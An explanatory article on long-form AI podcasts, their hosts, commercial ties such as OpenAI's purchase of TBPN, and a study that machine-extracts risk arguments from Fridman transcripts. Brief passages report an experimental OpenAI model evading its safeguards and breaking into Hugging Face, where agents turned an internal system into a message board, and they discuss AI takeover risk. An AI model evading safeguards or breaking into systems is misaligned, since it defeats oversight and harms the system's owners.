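# Long podcast interviews with AI researchers, their influence on policy debate, and the criticism they draw

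## The interviews, their hosts and their commentators

A long-form interview with an AI researcher is a recorded conversation of about an hour or more that the host releases mostly uncut, usually with a transcript. The guests design AI systems, run the companies that build them, or study where the technology is going. Many come from frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They explain how they think the systems work, guess when AI will match human abilities, and say how worried they are. *Between Hype and History*, a February 2026 review essay in American Affairs, judges that outsiders have mostly described this world badly. The recordings partly make up for the lack of good descriptions.

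The interviews are long. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that lasted two hours and 22 minutes. About a week earlier he had released one with Elon Musk that lasted two hours and 49 minutes. A few of his recordings last more than seven hours.

### Making an episode

Patel (2026), in *How I prep for interviews*, says he prepares for about a week per guest, far longer than the conversation itself. He reads the guest's papers, makes flashcards to remember the material, and writes working code for the algorithms he expects to discuss. Days into preparing for Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), Patel realised that he still did not understand the basics of how the method fits with neural networks. In ordinary deep learning, a calculation shows how much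 each adjustable number in the network contributed to the error. A reward comes from outside the network, and he could not see how it would guide the adjustment of any particular number.

For an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he told Mercury's *Deep Dives* that he would read most of the laboratory's papers from the previous couple of years, and that he had talked to a dozen AI researchers. Some guests defeat this approach. Ilya Sutskever co-founded a laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, whose work outsiders don't know, so nobody can draw up the reading list. (Patel's view is that if somebody could, the interview would be less interesting.)

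Most episodes have a single guest, but hosts sometimes interview several researchers together. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) has three guests: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, now at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. An advertisement on the episode's page describes what follows the recording. An editor posts a rough cut, and an AI agent matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to, suggests edits, and then proposes short clips for him to approve. The finished page carries timed chapter titles, sponsors' messages and the transcript. Some shows also add excerpts. 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, which runs about three and a half hours, opens with an extract from later in the conversation, and its web page puts a series of long highlighted excerpts above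 the full text.

Interviews published "largely whole" may still be heavily edited. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who argued early that AI would improve mainly by getting bigger, talked to Patel for several hours in August 2024 on condition that no audio or video be released. Branwen writes in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that they edited the resulting transcript of roughly 15,000 words by rearranging some questions, cutting padding and adding links. Patel then re-enacted the conversation on camera with a friend, whom he covered with a computer-generated avatar. Branwen's own copy of the transcript also contains bracketed remarks that he added afterwards. Few episodes are altered this much, but the questions in a transcript may not appear in the order they were asked, which matters to a reader who wants to know what prompted an answer.

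### Beside a news quotation, a paper and sworn testimony

In a news story, a reporter usually quotes only a sentence or two from an interview, so readers see neither the question nor what the speaker said next. A podcast transcript includes both, so anyone can check whether the speaker attached a condition to an alarming statement. But a reporter has time to call people who disagree, and newspapers have a routine for printing corrections. A podcast host can challenge a guest during the conversation only with what he already knows, and any error he misses stands until a listener complains.

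Scientific papers are easier to check than interviews, because authors have to set out their data and method and other groups can repeat the work. A podcast guest can say "20%" without showing a calculation. Guests can also discuss things that have no place in a paper, such as a hunch about the year 2030 or the failed attempts behind a result. Branwen argues that papers misreport where ideas come from by presenting a tidy story of insight and leaving out the trial and error. This is one writer's complaint, but it partly explains why people who could read the papers also listen to the podcasts.

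Testimony under oath differs most from a podcast interview. A witness who lies to a court or to a committee of Congress risks prosecution, and the witness cannot choose the questioners, who can demand documents. A podcast guest accepts the invitation, can decline any question, and often has to keep an employer's information confidential. Patel introduced his three guests in September 2026 by saying that they worked at fairly open companies and so could "actually say things on the record". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mission*, an earlier note to his readers, he worried that as the laboratories become more secretive, the best people can no longer explain their thinking clearly. He knew of nobody else who was both as good as Andrej Karpathy, his guest in October 2025, and free to talk. He also complained that some of the questions he cares about most need hours or days of calculation, which nobody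 can do aloud.

### The shows

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started *The Artificial Intelligence Podcast* in 2018 and renamed it after himself in 2020. His rise began with a 2019 preprint which found that drivers using Tesla's semi-autonomous system stayed attentive. Other researchers criticized its small sample and its methods, but Elon Musk praised it and gave Fridman an interview, and Fridman's viewing figures climbed. He has since interviewed politicians, athletes and musicians as well as scientists, and has close to five million subscribers on YouTube. He is a gentle interviewer. Manolis Kellis, a colleague at MIT, calls him a listener with no agenda, but Helen Lewis complained in *The Atlantic* that he let Donald Trump make false claims unchallenged in 2024.

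Specialist shows have smaller audiences that already care about the subject. Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, and he challenges guests by putting the other side's case. When Mowshowitz urged people worried about AI not to speed its development, Wiblin cited the researcher Paul Christiano, who doubted that slowing things a little in one place would achieve much. Mowshowitz also told Wiblin that 80,000 Hours' own advice about jobs at AI laboratories was very wrong. Wiblin replied that the advice amounted to "it's complicated", and the exchange comes first in the published highlights.

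Patel started his podcast in 2020 as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin, often recording from his bedroom. He called it *The Lunar Society*, after the eighteenth-century Birmingham club where James Watt, Erasmus Darwin and others discussed science and industry. He dropped the name because people thought it was a cryptocurrency podcast. His first guests were mostly economists and authors. A listener paid him $10,000 to work on the show full-time for six months. In an August 2024 progress update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled having been "2 months away from quitting" for two years.

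The show turned to AI within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with interviews of Sutskever, the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. By September 2024, TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) had called the show vital listening for people who work on AI, and the magazine had put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in the field. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, from December 2026, gives him more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers. A guest's fame is a poor predictor of how well an episode does. As of the 2024 update, his most popular guest was Sarah Paine, a historian, and a technical conversation with two friends who research AI, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had done better than earlier episodes with famous chief executives. He had expected that conversation to be too hard for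 most people. He concluded that stopping to explain things for the audience was patronising, though one reader wrote in to disagree strongly.

Patel presses his guests on their ideas, but much less on their companies' conduct. He says that vague answers bore him, and that he has trained himself to draw out a claim and then push against it. American Affairs observes that he rarely raises hot-button issues, even with founders who are in the news, and credits this for the trust that lets guests think aloud. Columbia Journalism Review describes the same habit less kindly. In 2026, an experimental OpenAI model evaded its safeguards and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI database. Lawmakers called for investigations, while Patel delivered a monologue on how the AI agents had organised themselves. Both descriptions seem right. Listeners can learn from his show why a researcher expects a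 training method to work, but it is a poor source on whether the researcher's employer broke the law.

American Affairs also argues that Patel has no financial conflict of interest, since no AI laboratory has ever employed him. But xAI, which the review lists among the major laboratories, advertised its Grok Bot on the page of Patel's three-guest episode in September 2026.

Newspapers and magazines also cover AI in podcasts, with some of the same people. Patel was a guest on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, in March 2025. In *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), The Ezra Klein Show, also from the *Times*, interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI resembles earlier powerful technologies and that society can handle it in similar ways. These programmes require less technical knowledge, and Klein began by asking what kind of technology AI is. They may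 also be shorter. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* covered a year of AI, from data centres to fears of extinction, in 32 minutes. By contrast, investors or AI companies own some other shows.

### The guests' vocabulary

Five terms come up in nearly every conversation about the future of AI.

**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some speakers use the term to mean a system that could replace any office worker, while others mean one that could make scientific discoveries. The same system might meet one definition years before the other.

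**Superintelligence** is AI much better than humans at almost everything.

A **timeline** is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that would leave AIs more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that these probabilities were not far apart and that either one was high enough to call for a plan. Patel, the host, defends his own essay predicting superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

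**Recursive self-improvement** means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research. O'Neill set out the usual argument in the September episode. If an AI becomes even slightly better than every human at AI research, its owner can run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and run them faster as chips improve. People who hold this view expect the number of copies to outweigh every other obstacle. Schulman gave a reason for doubt. A model may write far more code than a person and still not make its user a hundred times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or cannot check its own work. Much of the disagreement about timelines is about how long those weaknesses will last.

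**Takeover risk** is the probability a speaker gives to AI systems taking control from people. It is separate from the timeline, because someone can expect superintelligence soon and think it will probably be benign. Kokotajlo and Erdil spent part of their debate on this risk, asking how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

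### From recordings to a book

*The Scaling Era* (Patel, 2025) is a history assembled from the podcast's interviews. Patel wrote it with Gavin Leech, the podcast's former head of research, and Stripe Press published it in October 2025. The title refers to the years in which developers found that AI models improve predictably as they grow and get more data and computing power. The book draws on more than a hundred recorded conversations but features only about twenty people. Patel and Leech arranged excerpts from the transcripts by theme in eight chapters, including ones on scaling, safety and the pace of progress. The book also has over 170 definitions and illustrations to help newcomers.

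The arrangement makes the book readable, but it also makes separate interviews read like a debate. Amodei's answer on why scaling works (that nobody knows yet) comes directly before one from his co-founder Jared Kaplan, then one from Sutskever on whether it will lead to real reasoning. Each was talking to Patel on a different day and could not respond to the others. Readers can check most of this against the podcast transcripts, but the interviews with Kaplan and the risk researcher Ajeya Cotra had not appeared before.

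The last chapter collects predictions of when AGI will arrive, which range from 2025 to 2040, though some people decline to answer. According to a footnote on the chapter's title, which Arena Magazine points out, every interviewee uses a different definition of AGI, so two people who name 2030 may be predicting different events. American Affairs is therefore wrong to praise the chapter as an apples-to-apples comparison, but its criticism of who is missing is more convincing. The book leaves out Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that large language models are a dead end, and Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that scaling will hit a limit. Most of the dissent comes from François Chollet, who created a well-known test of machine reasoning. The book will be useful to historians as a record of what one circle of people believed while they were building the technology,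 before anyone knew how it would turn out, but it isn't a survey of the field.

### The written commentary

The transcripts have also prompted commentary posts, in which an analyst goes through an interview point by point and judges each claim. The most regular author of these is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. 80,000 Hours introduced him as someone who had spent as much time as anyone in the world following AI's progress in detail. He is openly opinionated, and said in that interview that people who directly advance the most capable systems are doing "a bad thing". Commentators like him depend on transcripts because three hours of video is hard to search and quote. Their audience may also differ from the host's, since Branwen reports that almost nobody both watches Patel's episodes and reads them.

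## Why researchers and companies choose the long interview

A researcher who agrees to a three-hour interview gives up part of a working day and risks saying something an employer would rather keep quiet. Guests have explained why they do it anyway, and companies have published some of their own reasons. People tend to describe their own motives favorably, so it helps to compare their stated reasons with what they did and how they benefited.

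### What guests hope to gain

Gwern Branwen has given the fullest account of why a guest agreed to an interview. He had met Patel at a private conference, liked him, and kept in touch. As Patel interviewed more people connected with scaling, Branwen wanted to put his own small part in that story on the record. He also wanted to help a podcaster he thought better than the more famous ones, and to satisfy the people who kept telling him to go on a podcast. He refused to release audio or video because of past attacks on himself or his family and long-term trends in cybersecurity. Patel could ask about anything, including what it was like for Branwen to grow up with impaired hearing.

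He wanted to put on record how he changed his mind. In the mid-2000s he read the argument that enough computing power would more or less produce intelligence, and thought it was ludicrous. Over the following years he watched neural networks get bigger and do more, and when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 he took it as the decisive test. People on Twitter were saying the results showed how badly scaling worked, which made him angry enough to write a long essay. He did not work at a laboratory, so no company history would have included any of this. He also wanted a transcript in particular because he sees published writing as a way to influence future AI models, which learn from text.

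Patel persuaded Branwen to set up a donation page. The episode's title gave Branwen's income as $12,000 a year, and over the next few years he received a six-figure sum and many offers of short-term housing. He moved towards the San Francisco Bay Area sooner than he had planned. He says the appeal did far better than he expected, so money probably wasn't why he agreed to the interview, but people who have heard what happened to him now have that reason to accept one.

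A long interview also has room for qualifications. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A week later, in *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on such systems. The company had used 10,000 agents, which got through 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 88 hours. Brown said that a group is less efficient than a single agent, which has all the context to itself. Patel worked out that one person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to get through as many tokens, and was surprised that so many agents didn't lose more efficiency by working in parallel. Brown began his reply by admitting that "we don't have very good science" on groups of that size. A short news story about the announcement would probably have left out this caveat, which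 matters to anyone wondering whether 100,000 agents would do better still. The exchange shows that the format lets a guest add caveats, though Brown didn't say that he came on the show to do so.

Some guests come to warn the public, most clearly those who have left their companies. In October 2026, David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, went on Ezra Klein's show. *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'* (Leeman, 2026) reports that he called the technology an "alien mind" when Klein pressed him to define it. The same month, the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose started a twice-weekly programme with NPR, the American public radio network. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they used its second episode to let two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired tell their side of the story and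 describe what worried them. Guests in that position may sincerely want both to warn the public and to influence how it sees their dismissal, and the two motives are hard to separate.

Researchers don't need three hours to give a warning, either. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he reached a huge audience with a tweet saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, the venture capitalists who host *All-In*, a podcast that favours fast and unregulated development, spent part of an episode discussing whether he was part of a "psyop". Columbia Journalism Review quotes one of them, David Sacks, asking what new evidence Coxon had offered. The psyop theory deserves little attention, but Sacks's question was fair. In a long interview, a host could have asked Coxon that question on the spot, and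 listeners could have judged his answer.

Recruiting is an obvious motive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Many of Patel's listeners work on AI or would like to, and laboratories compete to hire them. A researcher who explains an interesting problem well for two hours is advertising the job, whether or not anyone planned it. The evidence does not include a statement from a guest or company that an interview took place for this reason.

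Companies are more open about wanting to reach listeners without a reporter choosing the quotations. They can also choose their audience by choosing the show. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Peter McCrory, its head of economics, went on *Odd Lots*, a Bloomberg podcast about markets. In The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, they discuss hiring, productivity, how slowly businesses take up new models, and whether competition leaves room for safety. Most of this would interest investors and economists, and the hosts, who are journalists, let the guests answer at length.

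A company's press staff may still be present during the interview. In October 2026 Mark Guiducci, the editorial director of *Vanity Fair*, was recording a podcast interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He brought up a journalist whose 29-year-old daughter had killed herself after talking to ChatGPT. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide* that a publicist then broke in from behind the camera to say that two minutes were left, and asked whether they could use them to discuss the future of AI. Altman looked puzzled and said he would answer. Guiducci asked whether companies should share chat logs to help with mental health treatment, and Altman said not without people's consent. *Vanity Fair* then posted the interruption online, so the publicist drew more attention to the subject than the question alone would have. Most interviews don't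 show such an interruption, and listeners can't tell what the company and the host agreed beforehand.

### Secrecy and securities law

Laboratories publish less than they used to, a change that American Affairs says happened over about five years. It also says that the people building the systems are generally willing to explain what they are doing. Researchers may talk on podcasts because they can no longer write papers, but these two observations don't establish that.

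There is little evidence that researchers give long interviews because their employers restrict what they publish, and some evidence suggests the opposite. An employer that forbids a paper usually has the same reason to forbid an interview on the same subject. Patel went to fairly open companies for his three-guest discussion because he wanted details of what was happening at the frontier. If secrecy led researchers to give interviews, he should have found the best talkers at the most secretive companies. Brown works at one of the more closed laboratories, but his interview began with a result that his employer had announced the week before. It therefore added explanation to an official announcement rather than replacing a paper the company chose not to publish. A survey asking researchers what they had wanted to publish, and where they said it instead, would be much better evidence than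 these examples.

Securities law is a newer restriction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discourages public events that promote a company's shares shortly before it first sells them. The Information describes a "quiet period" that runs from the public filing of a prospectus until the filing takes effect, just before the sale. Managers generally avoid public interviews during this period. But SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, gave a video interview to an investor, Gavin Baker, and SpaceX linked to the recording from the website it had set up for its share sale.

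Anthropic is the best example of how the rule affects an AI laboratory. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. The notice is a few sentences long, cites the regulation that allows it, and states that it is not an offer to sell securities. Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). By The Information's definition, the quiet period lasted a little over three weeks.

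Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* exaggerates when it complains that the organisation that knows most about Anthropic is legally unable to tell anyone anything, while thousands of people who know less can say what they like. In September, between the two filings, Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Anthropic also published a prospectus of about 300 pages. Former employees, podcast hosts and analysts with no part in the share sale were free to talk throughout. An Anthropic researcher may have turned down a podcast that autumn on a lawyer's advice, but without a named case the quiet-period rule deserves little weight.

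The law's influence is easier to see in the prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest that any company going public has made. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played the danger down "quite a lot", complaining that it mentions existential risk only briefly and was written to sound like a normal company's filing. They judge it against different standards. The language is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild next to Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. What the company's leaders say aloud is a better guide to how worried they are.

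### OpenAI buys a talk show

OpenAI had been sending guests to other people's programmes, and on 2 April 2026 it bought one, the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN). TBPN is a live talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, who had both been entrepreneurs and investors, launched it in 2024 and modelled it on a sports broadcast. Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Altman had appeared on it.

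In a memo to staff that OpenAI (2026) published, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, explained why the company was buying TBPN. She wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" because OpenAI is driving a large technological change. In her view, this gave the company a responsibility to help create a space for a "real, constructive conversation" about AI, centred on builders and users. TBPN already had that conversation every day, she argued, so buying the show and helping it grow made more sense than building another. The hosts' ideas about communications and marketing had also impressed her, and she wanted their help, outside the show, with how OpenAI presents AI to the world.

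The same memo promised editorial independence. TBPN would continue to choose its guests and run its own programming, which Simo called "foundational to their credibility". TBPN would be part of OpenAI's strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer.

Neither side disclosed what OpenAI paid for TBPN, a profitable show. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, repeats the *Financial Times*'s figure of "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and puts the show's 2025 revenue at about $5 million. Even $100 million would be twenty times that revenue. Reports of what TBPN hoped to earn in 2026 differ: Shontell gives about $30 million, while Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* gives $15 million. The difference matters little because Axios also relays a report that the show's advertising business would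 wind down under OpenAI.

What it got in return was an audience and two presenters. An analysis in Fortune (2026) argues that the asset is a small and very specific group of founders, investors and operators who already trust the hosts. Shontell adds a more practical explanation. OpenAI had struggled with its public image for over a year, its post of chief communications officer was vacant, and Simo, who was overseeing communications, had championed the deal. (Some employees reportedly took the news for an April Fools' joke.)

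The sale drew immediate objections. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that Simo's promises contradict each other, because OpenAI cannot put a show inside corporate communications and also promise free reporting when it pays the staff and can replace them. It added that OpenAI could have sponsored the programme if it only wanted constructive conversation. Axios doubted that rival companies would still send their executives, and Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) expected the sale to put off at least some guests and viewers. Coogan told viewers on the day of the sale that he had known Altman for about 13 years and that Altman had invested in his first company.

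Lehane answered that the agreement contains a commitment to editorial independence. He told Semafor that the more people recognise the show as independent, "the more effective it's going to be", and cited Elon Musk's ownership of X as an example of what a big company can do for a media property. Semafor considered those benefits debatable at best. Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go easier on OpenAI, and Coogan said that because the show airs live, they "don't need to run anything through anyone".

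Coogan has a point about the live format, because OpenAI can't cut an awkward remark before viewers hear it. But it can still decide whether to keep paying the person who made it. Lehane's argument offers limited reassurance. He values independence because it makes the show effective, which gives OpenAI a good reason to keep its promise for as long as independence helps the company. A harsh series about OpenAI's conduct would be a better test of that promise. The terms are private, so outsiders can't see who could enforce the commitment or what would count as breaking it.

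Eight months later, Columbia Journalism Review found that TBPN's analysis stayed close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and considered this unsurprising given who owns the show. It quotes Hays, who responded to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face by saying that wherever there is fear, there is also "an opportunity for commercial solutions". The sale may not be the cause, though. The show was already friendly to the industry in April, Altman and Coogan already knew each other, and a mouthpiece for OpenAI would have little reason to favour Anthropic, its closest competitor. Comparing the guest lists and questions from before and after April would show whether the show changed.

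Businesses have owned media for a long time. *OpenAI shifts strategy with acquisition of tech news network TBPN* reports that CNN's media reporter compared OpenAI with Westinghouse and Microsoft. Axios lists recent cases in finance, such as the trading company Robinhood, which launched its outlet Sherwood in 2023. In AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars committed to AI startups and produces *The a16z Show*, which carries the firm's name.

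### What hosts depend on

An independent host has no owner to please but still needs guests. The most sought-after guests work for a handful of organisations, and American Affairs describes how small that world is. Many of the researchers and executives know one another from university, earlier jobs or house parties, and many live within a few miles of each other. All seven of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI. Patel records in the same city and has had many casual, unrecorded conversations with these people. If a host embarrassed one guest, several others might soon hear about it.

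Friendship has a similar effect, and it also improves the interviews. Branwen agreed to talk because he already liked Patel, and a stranger asking the same questions would probably have got nothing. But a host may go easy on a friend without noticing, and listeners can't correct for this unless somebody mentions the friendship, as Branwen did in writing and Coogan did on air.

Patel's episode pages name the sponsors. Brown's interview had three: Jane Street, a trading firm; Antithesis, which sells software testing; and xAI's Grok Bot, which had also sponsored the three-guest episode. Brown is a researcher at OpenAI, a rival of xAI, so the concern that sponsorship could lead a host to flatter the sponsor matters less here than it would in an interview with someone from xAI, or when Patel compares the laboratories' products. Patel also recommends Grok Bot in his own words and says that his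 team uses it to make the animations in the show's advertisements, so he is a customer as well. None of this shows that a sponsor has ever changed a question, but listeners who know about the sponsorship can watch for questions he doesn't ask.

Patel's own opinions may shape the interviews more than money does. He expects superintelligence by 2030, and a host who shares a guest's main assumption is less likely to ask the guest to defend it. He does respond to people who don't share it. In November 2026, in a format he controlled, he had his general manager read out a comment from Jim, a reader from well outside his circle, who asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. Jim said that he did, and that he was seeing nothing like what Patel described. Patel replied that he does use AI daily, and that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that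 the models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive.

### The charge that the shows are too gentle

In *American Affairs*, a reviewer of *The Scaling Era* says that they, like many others, had come to rely on Patel's conversations for how to think about AI. The reviewer still describes the book as "a community talking to itself".

Oral historians have often recorded people with little power. Studs Terkel interviewed steelworkers and Alessandro Portelli documented the lives of coal miners because they assumed official archives had missed how workers saw things. Patel used the form to record people at the centre of power, including Zuckerberg, Nadella and Hassabis, and the review calls him "open-minded, if not sympathetic" towards their project. The defence of this approach is that outsiders' accounts are poor, which is a good reason to collect the interviews but doesn't explain why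 the interviewer should be so accommodating.

The review also argues that the guests disagree too much for the book to be mere hype. Some expect AGI within five years and others within decades, and some think present safety methods are adequate while others doubt that anyone can reliably control the systems. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who disagree about dates can still all gain if the public believes that AI is the most important technology in the world. The review partly concedes this when it says that Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, whom Patel interviewed after the book and whom some people call sceptics, dispute only whether AI will transform everything within years or "merely be a trillion-dollar industry".

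The book mostly omits politics. It contains no debate about whether federal law should override state AI laws or about export controls on chips, even though Patel has argued for export controls in his own writing. The reviewer considers this division of labour reasonable but frustrating.

Columbia Journalism Review is more critical. In his monologue on the Hugging Face attack, Patel asked how it worked, and compared the way the AI agents turned an internal system into a message board with Philip II of Macedon's assembly of the army that his son Alexander would lead into Persia. Most of the public was asking who would be responsible for the attack. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

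Patel's defenders reply that technical preparation draws out answers that hostile questioning doesn't. The American Affairs reviewer says Patel can ask why scaling behaves as it does, and what research into the inner workings of models has really shown, because he understands the answers. The exchange with Brown supports this. To get the admission about weak science, Patel had to know that running agents in parallel ought to have a drawback, and Brown had to feel safe enough to say that his field didn't know how large it was. An interviewer intent on accusing OpenAI of recklessness might have got a prepared statement.

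Patel also discusses the attack when his guest works for the company. His interview with Brown has a chapter called "Hugging Face and alignment" that lasts about 21 minutes. Other chapters cover the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models, and the declining quality of the written reasoning that people read to see what a model is doing. These are awkward subjects for an OpenAI employee, but Brown is a researcher and can't commit the company to anything. Its executives are the ones who could answer for its conduct.

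Defenders go too far when they treat trust and awkward questions as alternatives. When Guiducci asked Altman about a suicide, Altman answered, and it was the publicist who wanted to move on. But a magazine can risk annoying a press office because it doesn't need another OpenAI guest next month, and Patel may well need one. That seems to explain his restraint better than any general rule that hard questions make people stop talking. Nobody has tested that rule by having a well-prepared admirer and a well-prepared critic interview the same guest, then comparing the transcripts.

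## What the arguments in the transcripts consist of

Three business school researchers compared hundreds of transcripts from Lex Fridman's podcast to find out what guests disagree about when they disagree about the dangers of AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) broke the guests' arguments into premises, the stated or unstated claims that support a conclusion, and looked for those on which optimists and pessimists contradict each other. *Why They Disagree* concludes that the guests differ mostly over what AI will do and why, and less over what they value. The distinction matters because evidence can settle a dispute about facts but may never settle one about what makes life worth living.

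### How the software reads an interview

The show suits this kind of study because guests usually talk for two or three hours and the same host returns to the same themes. Koçak and colleagues collected 491 of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used official transcripts where these existed and transcribed the rest with a speech-recognition service that has a self-reported accuracy of 98%.

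Language models did most of the reading. At each stage, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one of Anthropic's Claude models did the same task separately. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared their answers with the source and wrote the final version, which could match both answers, one or neither.

The models begin by shortening the interview. They cut it into stretches of 10 to 20 minutes and summarise what the guest said about AI's risks and its effects on people. Fridman's side of the conversation drops out, along with digressions and everything on other subjects. The models then work from the summary, not the transcript, to list each conclusion and the premises that support it. They sort the premises into five types:

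- A **definition** sets out what a term covers. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said that true connection requires being deeply seen and understood.
- A **present fact** is something that is or was the case. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet.
- A **forecast** is something that will be the case. Sam Altman said that AI will make many jobs go away.
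- A **cause** links one thing to another. The investor Ray Dalio said that automation produces gaps in wealth.
- A **value** is a judgement of good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he prefers real human interaction.

The models also record which premises work together, which lead to others, and where the speaker moves from describing something to judging it. The paper calls the result a reasoning chain.

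Many of the arguments leave a premise unstated. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, told Fridman that keeping a superintelligence safe would mean writing the most complex software ever with no bugs for a hundred years or more. His argument also needs the premise that nobody has ever managed this, which he didn't state. The models fill these gaps on the assumption that the speaker means to be coherent, adding whatever premises the conclusion needs. A sympathetic reader does the same, but an argument can often be completed in more than one way, and nobody can ask the guest which one he had in mind.

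To check the results, one of the researchers trained two doctoral students in the scheme. The students extracted the arguments from thirty randomly chosen summaries themselves, then judged the models' extractions from the same summaries. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. In June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

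That is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. It is much weaker evidence about the interviews, because the students read the same model-written summaries and couldn't have noticed if a summary left out or changed something the guest said. The newer version of the software found almost twice as many arguments in the same thirty summaries, so any count of the guests' arguments depends partly on the software.

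### What a typical argument looks like

After the models removed conclusions unrelated to AI's risks, 1,943 remained, from 364 guest appearances. The typical chain has five premises and the longest has 15. Claims about present facts make up 40.9% of premises and claims about causes another 28.4%, so forecasts, definitions and values make up less than a third. This fits a show on which scientists and engineers explain how things work.

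About 76% of the conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise. Guests state 91% of the facts and 95% of the forecasts their arguments rely on, but leave out about a third of the causes, 40% of the definitions and 42.5% of the values. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers consider their values and definitions too obvious to mention. Another possibility is that Fridman didn't ask about them.

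The models may also add too many premises when they fill gaps in an argument. In their version of Marc Andreessen's argument that fear of a runaway superintelligence is unscientific, they supplied six of the ten premises. One of the six, that arguments for existential risk are "unfounded speculation", restates his conclusion, so it raises the number of premises without adding a reason to accept it.

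Pessimistic conclusions have an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic conclusions and 5.33 for neutral ones. The gap between pessimistic and neutral conclusions remains about half a premise after controlling for the topic, the date, and the speaker's profession and gender. The paper suggests that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue harder. Another possible explanation is that predicting catastrophe takes more steps, because several things have to go wrong, while an optimist can deny any one of them. But the difference is small, and the models could have produced it by adding a few redundant premises. On the same topic, optimists and pessimists don't differ in the kinds of premise they use, including how much they rely on forecasts or values.

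The models also assigned each conclusion up to three topics and marked it as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each. The guests reached 209 conclusions about extinction, compared with 396 about human identity, meaning and purpose. Most conclusions about misinformation (89 of 114) and the concentration of power (101 of 138) were pessimistic. Those about extinction were more evenly divided, with 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

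On similar topics, the odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one were less than half as high for technical staff in industry as for academics. Pessimism became somewhat more common after the release of ChatGPT.

These labels need careful interpretation. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, said that the present dangers come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from overly capable systems. The models classified this as optimistic about extinction risk and pessimistic about safety. That is defensible, but few listeners would consider him an optimist.

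### LeCun and Yampolskiy

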